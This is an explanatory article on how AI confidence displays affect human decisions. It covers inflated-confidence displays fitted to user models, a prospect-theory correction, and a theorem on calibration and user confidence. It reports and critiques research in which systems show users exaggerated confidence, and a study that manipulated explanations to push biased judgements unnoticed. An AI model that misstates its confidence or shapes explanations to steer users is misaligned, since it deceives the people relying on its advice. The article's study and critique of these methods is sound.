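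The participants used the advice well. Their average strategies for the three AI systems outperformed 97%, 87% and 92% of randomly generated ones, so changing the displayed confidence has less room to improve decisions than the halving example suggests. However, the conditions were favourable, because the photographs showed everyday objects and participants received feedback after every answer.

### Averages and unfamiliar displays

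A model of the average user may not describe any individual user. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw whether an AI was right and then revised their estimates of its accuracy, on average by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 of these responses from 240 people and found that the estimate didn't change in 67.3% of them. When it did change, the average revision was about 95% of the Bayesian one. The 95% figure covers only the cases where people changed their estimates, and some who reported the same estimate may have changed their minds slightly. Still, a display designed for someone who always makes half the Bayesian revision would suit few of these users.

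Some newer models allow for differences in how people use advice. *Mix and Match* treats the population as a mixture of several types of decision-maker who use advice differently. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* treats a user's trust as a hidden state that changes over time. Both models could help a designer who has enough data to identify a user's type or state.

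The choice of participants is another limit. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their model to crowd workers who got no feedback and were generally less accurate than the advice. Data from these workers provide little basis for predicting how advice will affect a doctor who is often right when the AI is wrong and who later learns the diagnosis.

Predicting the effect of a new display is harder than predicting behaviour under the old one. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave everyone nearly the same advice on a given question, so the displayed confidence varied mainly between questions. Confident advice appeared on easy questions, so a model's estimate of the effect of high displayed confidence can include the effect of an easy question. Assigning the displayed confidence at random within each question would separate the two. Users may also respond differently once high displayed confidence becomes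 common. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that users' own confidence shifts towards the AI's.

Before Vodrahalli and colleagues tested an inflated display, their model predicted that it would raise the share of changed responses by 9.1 percentage points and final accuracy by 1.9. The share of changed responses rose by an average of 3.3 points among participants in the United States and by 14.3 points among participants in Britain, whose accuracy rose by 5.2 points. The British participants did only the two tasks with the most accurate advice, which accounts for some of the difference. The model predicted the direction of the effects correctly in both countries but estimated their size poorly.

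## Fitting the displayed confidence to a model of the user

The inflated display in that test came from a formula with two adjustable numbers. Vodrahalli and colleagues searched by computer for the values that would lead their simulated user to the best final answers. The method needs only the AI's answers and confidence, so a designer can add it to a finished system without retraining the AI.

### The formula

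The formula starts from A, the log-odds of the AI's honest estimate. For a painting that is either Baroque or Renaissance, a positive A favours "Baroque" and a negative A favours "Renaissance". The display then gives "Baroque" the probability

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}, \qquad \alpha, \beta \ge 0.$$

The adjustment multiplies the size of the log-odds by α, adds β, restores the original sign and converts the result back into a probability. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's estimate unchanged.

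With α = 1 and β = 1, an honest 60% becomes 80.3%, because its log-odds rise from 0.405 to 1.405. An honest 90% becomes 96.1%, because its log-odds rise from 2.197 to 3.197. If the AI is instead 60% sure of "Renaissance", A is −0.405 and the formula gives −1.405, so "Baroque" gets 19.7% and "Renaissance" 80.3%. The recommended answer never changes, because α and β cannot be negative and so cannot reverse the sign of A.

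| Honest estimate | α = 1, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 0 | α = 0.5, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 73.9% | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| 60% | 80.3% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 84.5% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 98.8% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 81.3% |

β sets the lowest confidence the display can show. When β is 1, even advice that is barely better than a coin flip appears at 73% or more. α controls how quickly displayed confidence rises with the honest estimate, and a value below 1 can make the display underconfident, as in the last column. As long as α is above zero, stronger advice still looks stronger, so discrimination stays the same. If α is zero, every piece of advice appears with the same confidence.

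### Fitting the two numbers

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted α and β to the responses they had already used to build their user model. For each response, they passed the advice through the formula and fed the result to the model. The model returned the probability p that the person would change her response, and the new response r₂ if she did. They then calculated the expected loss,

$$(1-p)\,L(r_1, y) + p\,L(r_2, y),$$

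where r₁ is her first response, y is the right answer, and L is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability she gives to the right answer. Gradient descent works out how the total loss would change if α or β rose slightly, moves both a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. This requires a user model with usable derivatives, which is one reason the researchers built theirs from neural networks. They kept the user model frozen throughout, since otherwise the procedure could have lowered the loss by changing the simulated person instead of the display.

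Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff. A user assigns the right answer a probability of only 30%, and the AI's advice is correct. The honest display has a 40% chance of raising that probability to 55%, for an expected loss of 0.96. A stronger display has a 60% chance of raising it to 65%, which reduces the expected loss to 0.74. If she instead starts at 70% and the AI is wrong, each display has the same chance of moving her by the same amount, but toward the wrong answer. The stronger display then raises her expected loss from 0.53 to 0.77. The gain and the harm are nearly equal, so the stronger display is worthwhile only if the AI corrects users more often than it misleads them.

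The researchers say their goal is final accuracy, but log loss also falls when people become surer of answers they already had right. They note that the choice of loss is arbitrary and that a designer could use a different one where mistakes have very serious consequences.

The fitted β was large, so the displayed confidence jumps sharply at 50%, and an answer the AI barely favours appears with considerable confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues took this to mean that advice helps people little unless it is shown with enough confidence to make them respond. They used age, education and other personal details to fit the formula but not to apply it, and it transforms the AI's confidence in the same way for everyone, whatever their first answer.

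### When the best display is overconfident or underconfident

Vodrahalli and colleagues used an idealised case to explain why the best confidence figure to display could be a false one. In this case, the user either keeps her first response or adopts the displayed advice exactly, including its confidence. The designer knows which she will do and how often she and the AI are right at each level of confidence.

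One such user overvalues her own judgement and adopts advice only if its displayed confidence is more than 10 percentage points above her own. She is 75% sure, and is right in 75% of such cases, while the AI's honest estimate is 80%. She ignores a display of 80% but adopts anything above 85%. A display just over 85% lowers her expected log loss from 0.562 to 0.509. Her loss would be lower still, at 0.500, if she were willing to adopt the honest 80%, because the exaggerated display leaves her surer than she should be.

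The researchers found that no change to the display helps when the AI's honest estimate is between 45% and 55%. For example, if the user is completely undecided and the estimate is 55%, the display has to exceed 60% to influence her, and she would then do no better than if she had stayed undecided.

Their other example is a user who follows whichever opinion looks more confident but misjudges her own accuracy. If she gives "Baroque" a probability r, the true probability is only r². She is therefore overconfident when she favours "Baroque" and underconfident when she favours "Renaissance":

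| Her answer | How often she is right | AI's honest estimate | Best display | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baroque, 80% sure | 64% | 75% | Just above 80% | She adopts the advice |
| Renaissance, 70% sure | 91% | 80% | No higher than 70% | She keeps her own answer |

Inflation makes up for her overconfidence in the top row, and an underconfident display protects her good judgement in the bottom row.

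The calculation treats the user's accuracy and the AI's as separate averages. But when the user and the AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Their chances of being right must then add up to 100%, so the 64% and 75% in the top row can't both hold. In practice, a designer would need to know how often the AI is right given both opinions.

The method the researchers tested on people is also much simpler than this ideal. The best display in the table depends on the user's first response, but their formula ignores it. The main experiments tested only inflated confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues summarise the 2022 result as showing a benefit from both underconfident and overconfident displays, but there is much less evidence for underconfidence. Apart from this idealised case, the only evidence is from a further experiment, in which one group of 23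 people always saw a confidence of 75% on an art task where the advice was right about 90% of the time.

### Simulated gains

Before recruiting anyone, Vodrahalli and colleagues simulated the effect of the fitted display. They also made versions of the advice that were more accurate, by shifting it towards the right answers, or less accurate, by adding noise, and fitted new values of α and β to each version.

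| Accuracy of the advice | Final accuracy | Responses changed | Confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +0.7 points | +8.3 points | +0.097 |
| 79% | +1.9 points | +9.1 points | +0.114 |
| 85% | +3.1 points | +11.1 points | +0.131 |

The last column uses the slider's scale from −1 to 1, on which confidence in a wrong answer counts as negative.

The simulation used the same user model to choose the displayed confidence and to score it. It therefore shows that inflating confidence works if people behave like the model, and only an experiment can establish whether they do. The simulation also shows that the benefit depends on the adviser's accuracy. When the advice is 75% accurate, changing another 8.3% of responses adds less than one right answer per hundred.

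### The experiments in the United States and Britain

For the main experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 Americans for each of the four tasks and randomly assigned each person to the honest or the inflated display, so about 25 people saw each display in each task. They report that the inflated display raised accuracy and confidence in "nearly all" tasks, with larger gains in art and cities, where the advice was most accurate. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account of the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the gains in accuracy as about 2% to 6%.

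The researchers then showed the same display, without refitting it, to new participants in Britain, again with 50 people per task:

| Task | Final accuracy | Responses changed | Confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | +8.5 points | +10.1 points | +0.150 |
| Cities | +1.7 points | +16.9 points | +0.140 |

The p-value of 0.000004 from the American experiment is for the improvement from before the advice to after it. It shows that advice helped people, which would be true even if inflation had no effect. The comparison between inflated and honest displays pools the American and British participants, and gives p = 0.009 for final accuracy and p = 0.00000000004 for confidence in the right answer.

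The accuracy result is reasonably good evidence that inflating the displayed confidence helped on average in this pool of 300 people. But 200 of them did the art or cities task, where the researchers had expected the largest benefit. The pooled test is weak evidence about the effect on sarcasm or census records, where the advice was right 78% of the time.

The stronger result for confidence is less impressive than it looks, because average confidence in the right answer can rise without users making fewer mistakes. Take a user who is right 80% of the time and always places the slider halfway between the middle and the end, at 0.5. Her average confidence in the right answer is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. If a bolder display leads her to choose 0.7 every time, her average rises to 0.42, even though she is still right 80% of the time. That increase of 0.12 is close to the British participants'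 increase. *As Confidence Aligns* describes the same mechanism, in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's while their accuracy stayed the same.

The small number of questions also limits the result. Everyone doing a task answered the same 32 questions, and the researchers had used responses to those questions to fit the display. They fitted only two numbers, which left little room to tailor the display to particular questions. But the advice was wrong on only about three paintings and four city photographs, so the measured harm from confident wrong advice, the main danger of inflation, depends on how participants happened to react to about seven images.

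### Greater reliance on a better adviser

A simpler explanation of the gain is that the AI was better at the tasks than the participants were, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Stanford HAI gives much the same explanation, attributing the improvement to an AI that outperformed its users and users who made too little use of it. The accuracy figures from the first round of data collection fit this account:

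| Task | People alone | People after advice | AI alone | AI right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 57% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 60% |

The estimates in the last column assume that people and the AI make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same questions, they disagree less often, and the AI is right in an even larger share of those disagreements.

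On art, ten extra switches to the AI's answer would correct about eight mistakes and introduce about two, a net gain of nearly seven right answers. The net gain would be about five on cities, two on census records and between one and two on sarcasm. A display that pushed people towards the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad would therefore produce larger gains on art and cities, as the inflated display did in the American experiment.

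In every task, people with advice were less accurate than the AI alone. The gap was 14.6 points on art, so letting the AI decide would have raised accuracy there by more than inflating the displayed confidence did in any of the experiments.

The most direct evidence comes from a further experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which 100 Americans did the art task. Two of the four displays showed the same confidence for every painting, so participants could not use them to judge which advice to doubt.

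| Display | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Responses changed | Gain, adjusted for first responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimates | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 42% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted transformation | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 54% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 57% | 26.5 points |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 36% | 29.1 points |

To find the adjusted gains, the researchers sorted responses into 21 bins by the person's first response, calculated the gain in each bin and averaged the results. This average gives rare first responses as much weight as common ones, which is why the adjusted gains are so much larger than the raw differences.

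Displaying a constant 97.5% did about as well as the fitted transformation. If the fitted display had helped by making the AI's uncertainty easier to understand, a constant, which removes that information, should have produced a smaller gain. Groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but there was no sign that the shape of the fitted curve mattered for accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues preferred the fitted version because it produced a similar gain and changed more responses, which suggested to them that it would help a wider range of users.

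The share of changed responses is an imperfect guide to reliance because it includes responses where people moved the slider without changing their answer. Participants who always saw 97.5% changed fewer responses than those who saw honest estimates, yet they improved slightly more. In Britain, inflating the displayed confidence increased the number of changed responses more for cities than for art, but added far fewer right answers. Separate counts of how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong would show more clearly where the gains came from.

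The experiments may have made honest confidence look worse than it is. The researchers told participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time, but on art it was right 90% of the time. Some of the underuse could therefore have been a sensible response to the understated figure, which the researchers could have corrected without changing the confidence display.

The unmodified advice was also only roughly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.074, not far below the 0.089 of the rain-forecasting network that Nizri and colleagues recalibrated. The 0.074 covers all four tasks together, so the advice could have been underconfident on art and cities and overconfident elsewhere. The researchers produced the advice by averaging people's answers, which can easily lead to underconfidence because a few dissenters pull the average towards the middle. If this happened on art, some of the inflation brought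 the displayed confidence closer to the AI's real accuracy.

The improvement in accuracy was still real, and getting a person to follow a better adviser is worthwhile where the law or an employer requires that person to make the final decision. James Zou, the senior author, told Stanford HAI that people may need an adviser to be "pretty sure" before they take its opinion seriously. Participants often ignored advice given at 60% to 70% confidence and responded much more to advice at 80% to 90%. The experiments support inflating displayed confidence as a way to increase reliance on a more accurate AI, but they provide little evidence that it helps people rely on the AI more selectively.

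### Weaker advisers, experts and feedback

If the AI is less accurate than its user, the same push does harm. If a doctor is right 90% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, the AI is right in only 31% of their disagreements. Ten extra switches to the AI's answer, spread evenly over those disagreements, would turn about seven right answers into wrong ones and correct about three wrong ones.

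Inflation could still help this doctor if it made her switch only when the AI is more likely to be right than she is, for instance by strengthening advice that is already strong. The fitted transformation is poorly suited to this because its large β raises the displayed confidence of weak advice the most. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test an AI less accurate than its users, even in simulation. Their least accurate simulated adviser was right 75% of the time, while unaided participants averaged about 69%. They also acknowledge that they did not study experts, such as doctors making clinical decisions.

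The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect when people have useful knowledge of their own. When the AI was confident, users were less accurate than they would have been if they had simply followed it, so displaying even more confidence might have helped. In uncertain cases, the AI's figure added almost nothing, so exaggerating it would have helped little.

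Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, although this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement. The 2022 experiments could easily have missed this drop in effort, because participants had to answer before they saw the advice. In a workplace where the AI's advice appears with the case, exaggerated confidence might lead people to examine the case less carefully.

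Participants in the 2022 experiments received no feedback, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Li and Steyvers found that people who received feedback learned to correct even a display in which higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Disclosing the AI's calibration could also weaken the method. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), telling users how well calibrated an AI was helped them detect miscalibration, but they then trusted the uncalibrated AI too little and made no better decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues treated each user's behaviour as fixed and left adaptation over time to later research.

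### The warning against practical use and later work

Vodrahalli and colleagues write in the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that the methods "are not currently suitable for practical use", and they accept that the display can mislead users. They also toned down their main claim. They wrote in a preprint that they "demonstrate" that overconfident advice can improve performance, but the conference version describes "an initial exploration" that suggests it can.

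Vodrahalli and colleagues still argue in the same version that designers with an accurate enough model of the user could use the method. With perfect knowledge of how a person uses advice, a designer could correct for that person's biases exactly. Since no model is perfect, they propose fitting the display in a way that allows for errors in the user model, but leave this to future work. Zou also defended the approach to Stanford HAI, saying that people may ignore calibrated advice when it sounds vague. He accepted that an overconfident AI could talk someone into a mistake.

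No independent group appears to have repeated the four-task experiment. The closest later work, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), applies the same method to explanations. Li and Yin trained a neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation showing how much each feature counted for or against that recommendation. They then used gradient descent to find the explanation most likely to lead to a chosen decision, while requiring the explanation to support the AI's original recommendation. Their user models predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

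When Li and Yin used the method to improve decisions, people became significantly more accurate in most of the four tasks. When they used it to push people towards biased judgements, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, decisions became significantly less fair. Participants generally noticed nothing unusual about the explanations in either case.

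Dreyfuss and Hoong looked for similar gains without showing false figures. Partly to avoid deception, they truthfully told loan specialists whether the AI's score was above or below a cut-off. The best cut-off closed about 40% of the gap between specialists who saw exact scores and an ideal Bayesian, and decisions took about 7% less time. Given the choice, more than half of the specialists preferred such a statement, or no AI, to the exact score. However, as in the 2022 work, following the AI more closely was almost certain to help.

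## Correcting for the way people perceive probabilities

Vodrahalli and colleagues needed thousands of recorded responses to fit their transformation. Nizri and colleagues instead used a ready-made curve from behavioural economics that describes how people perceive probabilities. They argue that people act on probabilities as they perceive them, so if people perceive a displayed 90% as 80%, a system whose calibrated estimate is 80% should display 90%. Their method first calibrates the model and then applies the inverse of the curve to each probability.

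### The weighting function and its inverse

The curve comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight* w(p), which can differ from the outcome's probability p. The standard formula, from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), is

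$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is less than 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71. This estimate for Americans comes from a survey of risk preferences in 53 countries (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017, *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*).

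For a stated 90%, the top of the fraction is 0.9^0.71 = 0.928. The sum in the brackets is 0.928 + 0.195 = 1.123, and raising it to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.177. The weight is 0.928/1.177, or about 79%. A stated 10% gets a weight of 17%. The curve overweights probabilities below about 39% and underweights those above it.

The inverse has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by trying different values. For an honest 80%, it gives 90.9%. Nizri and colleagues used an approximation that replaces γ with 1/γ in the exponents inside the fraction:

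$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\left(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

For an honest confidence of 80%, the approximation gives 94.3%. The last column below shows the weight that the curve assigns to the approximate figure. If the approximation were exact, this column would match the first.

| Honest estimate | Exact inverse | Approximate formula | Weight given to the approximate figure |
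|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 13.5% | 13.4% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 81.9% | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 100.7% | – |

Nizri and colleagues report an average error of just under one percentage point across the whole range, but the errors are larger at high probabilities. By their own theory, users shown the adjusted figures would act as if an original estimate of 80% were 85% and an original estimate of 90% were nearly certain. The formula exceeds 100% for original estimates above about 91%, so the display needs a cap, which makes estimates of 92% and 99% look equally certain. People give certainty extra weight. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, the step from 99% to 100% affects choices more than the step from 10% to 11%. The experiments therefore tested a stronger inflation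 of high probabilities than prospect theory calls for.

Even the exact inverse gives inconsistent figures when the same forecast is worded differently. It displays an 80% chance of rain as 91%, which implies a 9% chance of a dry day, but it displays a 20% chance of a dry day as 13.5%. The correction also shrinks small risks, so a user who takes the displayed figures at face value would think a 10% risk was 4.5%.

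### The rain and loan experiments

Nizri and colleagues tested the method on American crowd workers, using a neural network's predictions about Australian weather and about loans. They calibrated the network with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls to the relation between the network's figures and the actual outcomes. On the loan data, this reduced the ECE from 0.064 to 0.006. Each participant saw one of five displays:

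- the network's original probabilities
- the calibrated probabilities
- the calibrated probabilities with the correction
- the original probabilities with the correction
- a control with figures like those in the third display, but with outcomes drawn at random

In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts, with 30 people assigned to each display. For each forecast, they imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel it. They then saw whether it had rained, recalled the forecast and the outcome, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

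The loan experiment had 175 participants, 35 per display, who each judged 20 applications. For each application, they read the borrower's details and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. They could revise the rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment, and then learned whether the borrower had repaid. A good decision earned 5 or 10 cents, depending on how firm the rating was, and a bad one lost the same amount. A rating of 3 earned nothing.

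The main measure was the correlation between the displayed probabilities and a participant's ratings. In both experiments, it was highest for the calibrated and corrected display. The difference from each of the other displays was statistically significant, except in the loan experiment, where the difference from the display that corrected the original probabilities without calibrating them first was not. That experiment therefore doesn't establish that calibrating first improved the correlation.

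Calibration alone barely changed the correlation, which was slightly higher than with the original probabilities for rain and slightly lower for loans. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the displays, except that it was lower for the random control. Nizri and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to express their trust as a number, and that their actions may be a better measure of it.

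### Following the prediction and deciding well

A higher correlation means that people's ratings follow the displayed figures more closely, but the ratings can do so without the decisions getting better. The loan bonus shows the difference. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible should give a 5 whenever repayment is more likely than not and a 1 whenever it is less likely. Suppose four loans have repayment chances of 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%:

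| Ratings for the four loans | Expected bonus | Correlation with the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 20 cents | 0.86 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 18 cents | 0.98 |

The second participant follows the predictions more closely and earns less.

Participants earned $0.31 on average, far less than they could have. The calibrated network was right about 81% of the time, so someone who always followed its recommendation with a 5 or a 1 would have averaged about $1.22. The $0.31 includes the random control group, but even if that group earned nothing, the others averaged only about $0.39. Nizri and colleagues don't report bonuses or accuracy for each display, so their results don't show whether the correction improved decisions. The rain experiment had no right answer to score, because the decision to cancel depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

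The correlation could also have risen without any misperception to correct. A participant might take every figure at face value and give ratings that rise in proportion to it, with random variation of about one point. If half the honest forecasts are 20% and half are 80%, the correlation is 0.77. The approximate formula would display these forecasts as 13% and 94%, and the correlation would rise to 0.85 only because the figures are more spread out while the random variation stays the same.

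The random control doesn't rule this out. Its lower correlation shows that people relied less on forecasts that kept failing, whatever the figures looked like. A better control would stretch the probabilities by a similar amount using a formula unrelated to prospect theory, such as doubling the log-odds, which also turns 80% into 94%. The original probabilities are a partial test. If they were overconfident, as is common for neural networks, they were already stretched, yet ratings followed them about as closely as they did the calibrated figures. But Nizri and colleagues don't report whether the network was overconfident or underconfident.

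Participants in the loan experiment also had their own view of each borrower. If they were too confident in that view, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were, the right size of the correction would depend on their overconfidence and not on γ.

### Decision weights and perceived probabilities

The method assumes that a decision weight is a perceived probability. Economists estimate these weights from choices, usually about money. Suppose a person values a 90% chance of winning $25 at $19.70. If every dollar is worth the same to her, her decision weight is 79%. But she may know that the chance is 90% and dislike the risk of getting nothing. Displaying 97% would then give her a false belief and push her to accept a risk she doesn't want. The display can be defended as a translation of the honest estimate only if she misreads the original figure.

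In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) distinguished decision weights from perceived probabilities. They wrote that a decision weight depends mainly on how likely an event seems, which may itself be biased, but also on other factors, such as how vague the probability is.

Economists still disagree about whether the weights reflect tastes or mistakes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, had 184 people put a price on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one box chosen at random, and the "mirror" version paid the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50. People priced both versions too low when most boxes held money and too high when few did. The pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, where taste for risk can't affect the value because the payment is certain. People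 who showed the pattern strongly in one version also tended to show it strongly in the other. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting is a mistake people make when an option is hard to value.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the result to confusing instructions. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The remaining quarter mostly priced the mirrors correctly but still priced the lotteries as prospect theory predicts, which suggests that their lottery prices reflect a genuine attitude to risk. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the pattern remains in this quarter's average mirror prices, though it disappears at the median. In a shorter reply, Oprea added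 that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each error before continuing.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Kahneman and Tversky always regarded probability weights as irrational and derived them from general principles of perception. On this view, Oprea's findings support probability weighting. Wakker also describes earlier work that removes the weighting from people's choices to recover their true tastes for use in policy. That work has a similar aim to the corrected display, but it adjusts the analysis rather than the information people receive.

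If Oprea or Wakker is right, a correction need not override anyone's real preferences. But it doesn't follow that people who read 90% perceive 79%. The mirrors involved no chance, so participants can't have misperceived a probability. They had trouble combining amounts of money with the number of boxes. Someone who reads that an AI is 90% sure of its answer doesn't have to do that calculation, so they may not make the same mistake.

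*Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence from a setting closer to AI advice. The researchers reanalysed data from an earlier study of software that offers suggestions, and found that people used inaccurate suggestions too much and accurate ones too little, as the weighting curve predicts. But people might also behave this way if they were unsure how accurate the suggestions were.

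A more direct approach is to measure how likely people think an AI is to be right when it displays a given figure. In the moving-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, the average participant initially read 80% as 83%. Inverting their formula for that participant gives a display of 76% when the AI's actual confidence is 80%, while the prospect theory formula gives 94%. The two methods adjust the figure in opposite directions because participants began with a generally favourable view of the AI, which the weighting function doesn't account for.

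### Differences between people and settings

People tend to respond too weakly to differences in stated probability when they choose between gambles. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries, and found an average sensitivity of 0.68, where 1 means that people weigh probabilities correctly. The paper uses a version of the curve that works in log-odds. With its average values, a system would have to display about 89% for people to weigh it as 80%. This correction is close to multiplying the log-odds by 1.5.

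The average is a poor guide to any particular group. Differences in study design and participants explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity, and the strongest predictor was the method researchers used to elicit choices. Rieger and colleagues found significant differences between countries, and in a 2020 version of the study, Rieger and colleagues also report differences between men and women. If a system shows everyone 91% for an honest 80%, the standard formula implies these weights:

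| User's γ | Weight given to the displayed 91% |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 72% |
| 0.71 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 87% |
| 1.00 | 91% |

A value of γ estimated from gambles with known odds may not apply to a neural network's forecast, because, as Tversky and Kahneman noted, people's willingness to bet depends on the source of the uncertainty as well as its degree. The value can also differ between gains and losses, and a loan officer faces both, since the borrower may repay or default. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that their γ came from a general survey, and they plan to estimate it for specific settings.

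Experience may even reverse the bias. Imai and colleagues excluded studies in which people learn the odds by sampling outcomes, but they note that in many of these, people underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones. They also cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which people who saw sample outcomes alongside the stated odds no longer showed the usual insensitivity. Someone who uses the same AI every day and sees how its predictions turn out is in a similar position. The correction would then exaggerate figures she already weighs properly, at least until she learned to discount the exaggeration.

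## Calibration that takes account of the user's own confidence

Neither the inflation formula nor the prospect theory correction accounts for what the user already thinks about the case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez attribute some failures of calibrated confidence to the same omission, and propose calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's own confidence.

### The model

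Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give a patient a treatment that will either help or not. The AI has some of the facts, such as a scan. The doctor may have others, such as what she noticed during the examination. She first forms her own confidence that the treatment will help, which the theory sorts into a few ordered levels, such as low and high. Then she sees the AI's confidence and decides. Her payoff is higher when the decision suits the outcome.

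Both confidences are probabilities that the treatment will help, not that the advice is right. An AI confidence of 40% therefore means the AI is 60% confident that the treatment won't help.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that the doctor follows a *monotone policy*, in which higher confidence, hers or the AI's, never makes her less likely to treat. If she would treat when both figures are 70%, she would also treat when both are 80% and nothing else has changed. They call such a user rational, in a weaker sense than usual. A Bayesian who knew how often treatment helps at every combination of the two figures would follow those frequencies, even where treatment helped less often at higher confidence. A monotone user doesn't know them and takes a higher figure as a stronger reason to act.

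### The impossibility theorem

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the outcome becomes more likely as the user's own confidence rises, but every monotone policy does worse than the best possible policy. They don't prove that calibrated confidence always fails, or show how often it does.

An invented example is enough to prove that such situations exist. In this example, the user and the AI each have two possible levels of confidence, all four combinations are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

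| Own confidence | AI's confidence | Treatment helps | Best decision | Best monotone policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 55% | Treat | Don't treat |
| Low | 60% | 30% | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| High | 40% | 25% | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| High | 60% | 90% | Treat | Treat |

The pattern could arise if a conflict between the scan and the examination suggested a different illness, one that the treatment doesn't help.

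The AI is perfectly calibrated. When it displays 40%, treatment helps in 55% of the cases where the doctor has low confidence and 25% of those where she has high confidence, an average of 40%. When it displays 60%, the corresponding figures are 30% and 90%, an average of 60%. The doctor's own confidence is also informative, because treatment helps in 42.5% of all her low-confidence cases and 57.5% of her high-confidence ones.

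The best decisions are right in 55%, 70%, 75% and 90% of the four kinds of case, or 72.5% overall. A monotone doctor can't match this. If she treats when both confidences are at their lowest, she has to treat everyone, because every other patient comes with confidences at least as high. Only six monotone rules are possible:

| Rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never treat | 50% |
| Treat only if both confidences are high | 70% |
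| Follow her own confidence | 57.5% |
| Follow the AI's confidence | 60% |
| Treat unless both confidences are low | 47.5% |
| Always treat | 50% |

A monotone policy that leaves some decisions to chance is a mixture of these six, so it can't exceed 70% either.

The general proof needs only one conflict of this kind. The best decision is to treat when the chance of success exceeds a threshold c, which depends on the payoffs. Writing u(t, y) for the payoff, with t = 1 for treating and y = 1 if treatment helps, the threshold is

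$$c = \frac{u(0,0)-u(1,0)}{u(1,1)-u(0,1)+u(0,0)-u(1,0)}.$$

Monotone policies fall short if, at some level of AI confidence, the chance of success is above c for less confident users and below c for more confident ones. In the example, c is 50%. When the AI's confidence is 40%, the chance of success is 55% if the doctor's confidence is low and 25% if it is high.

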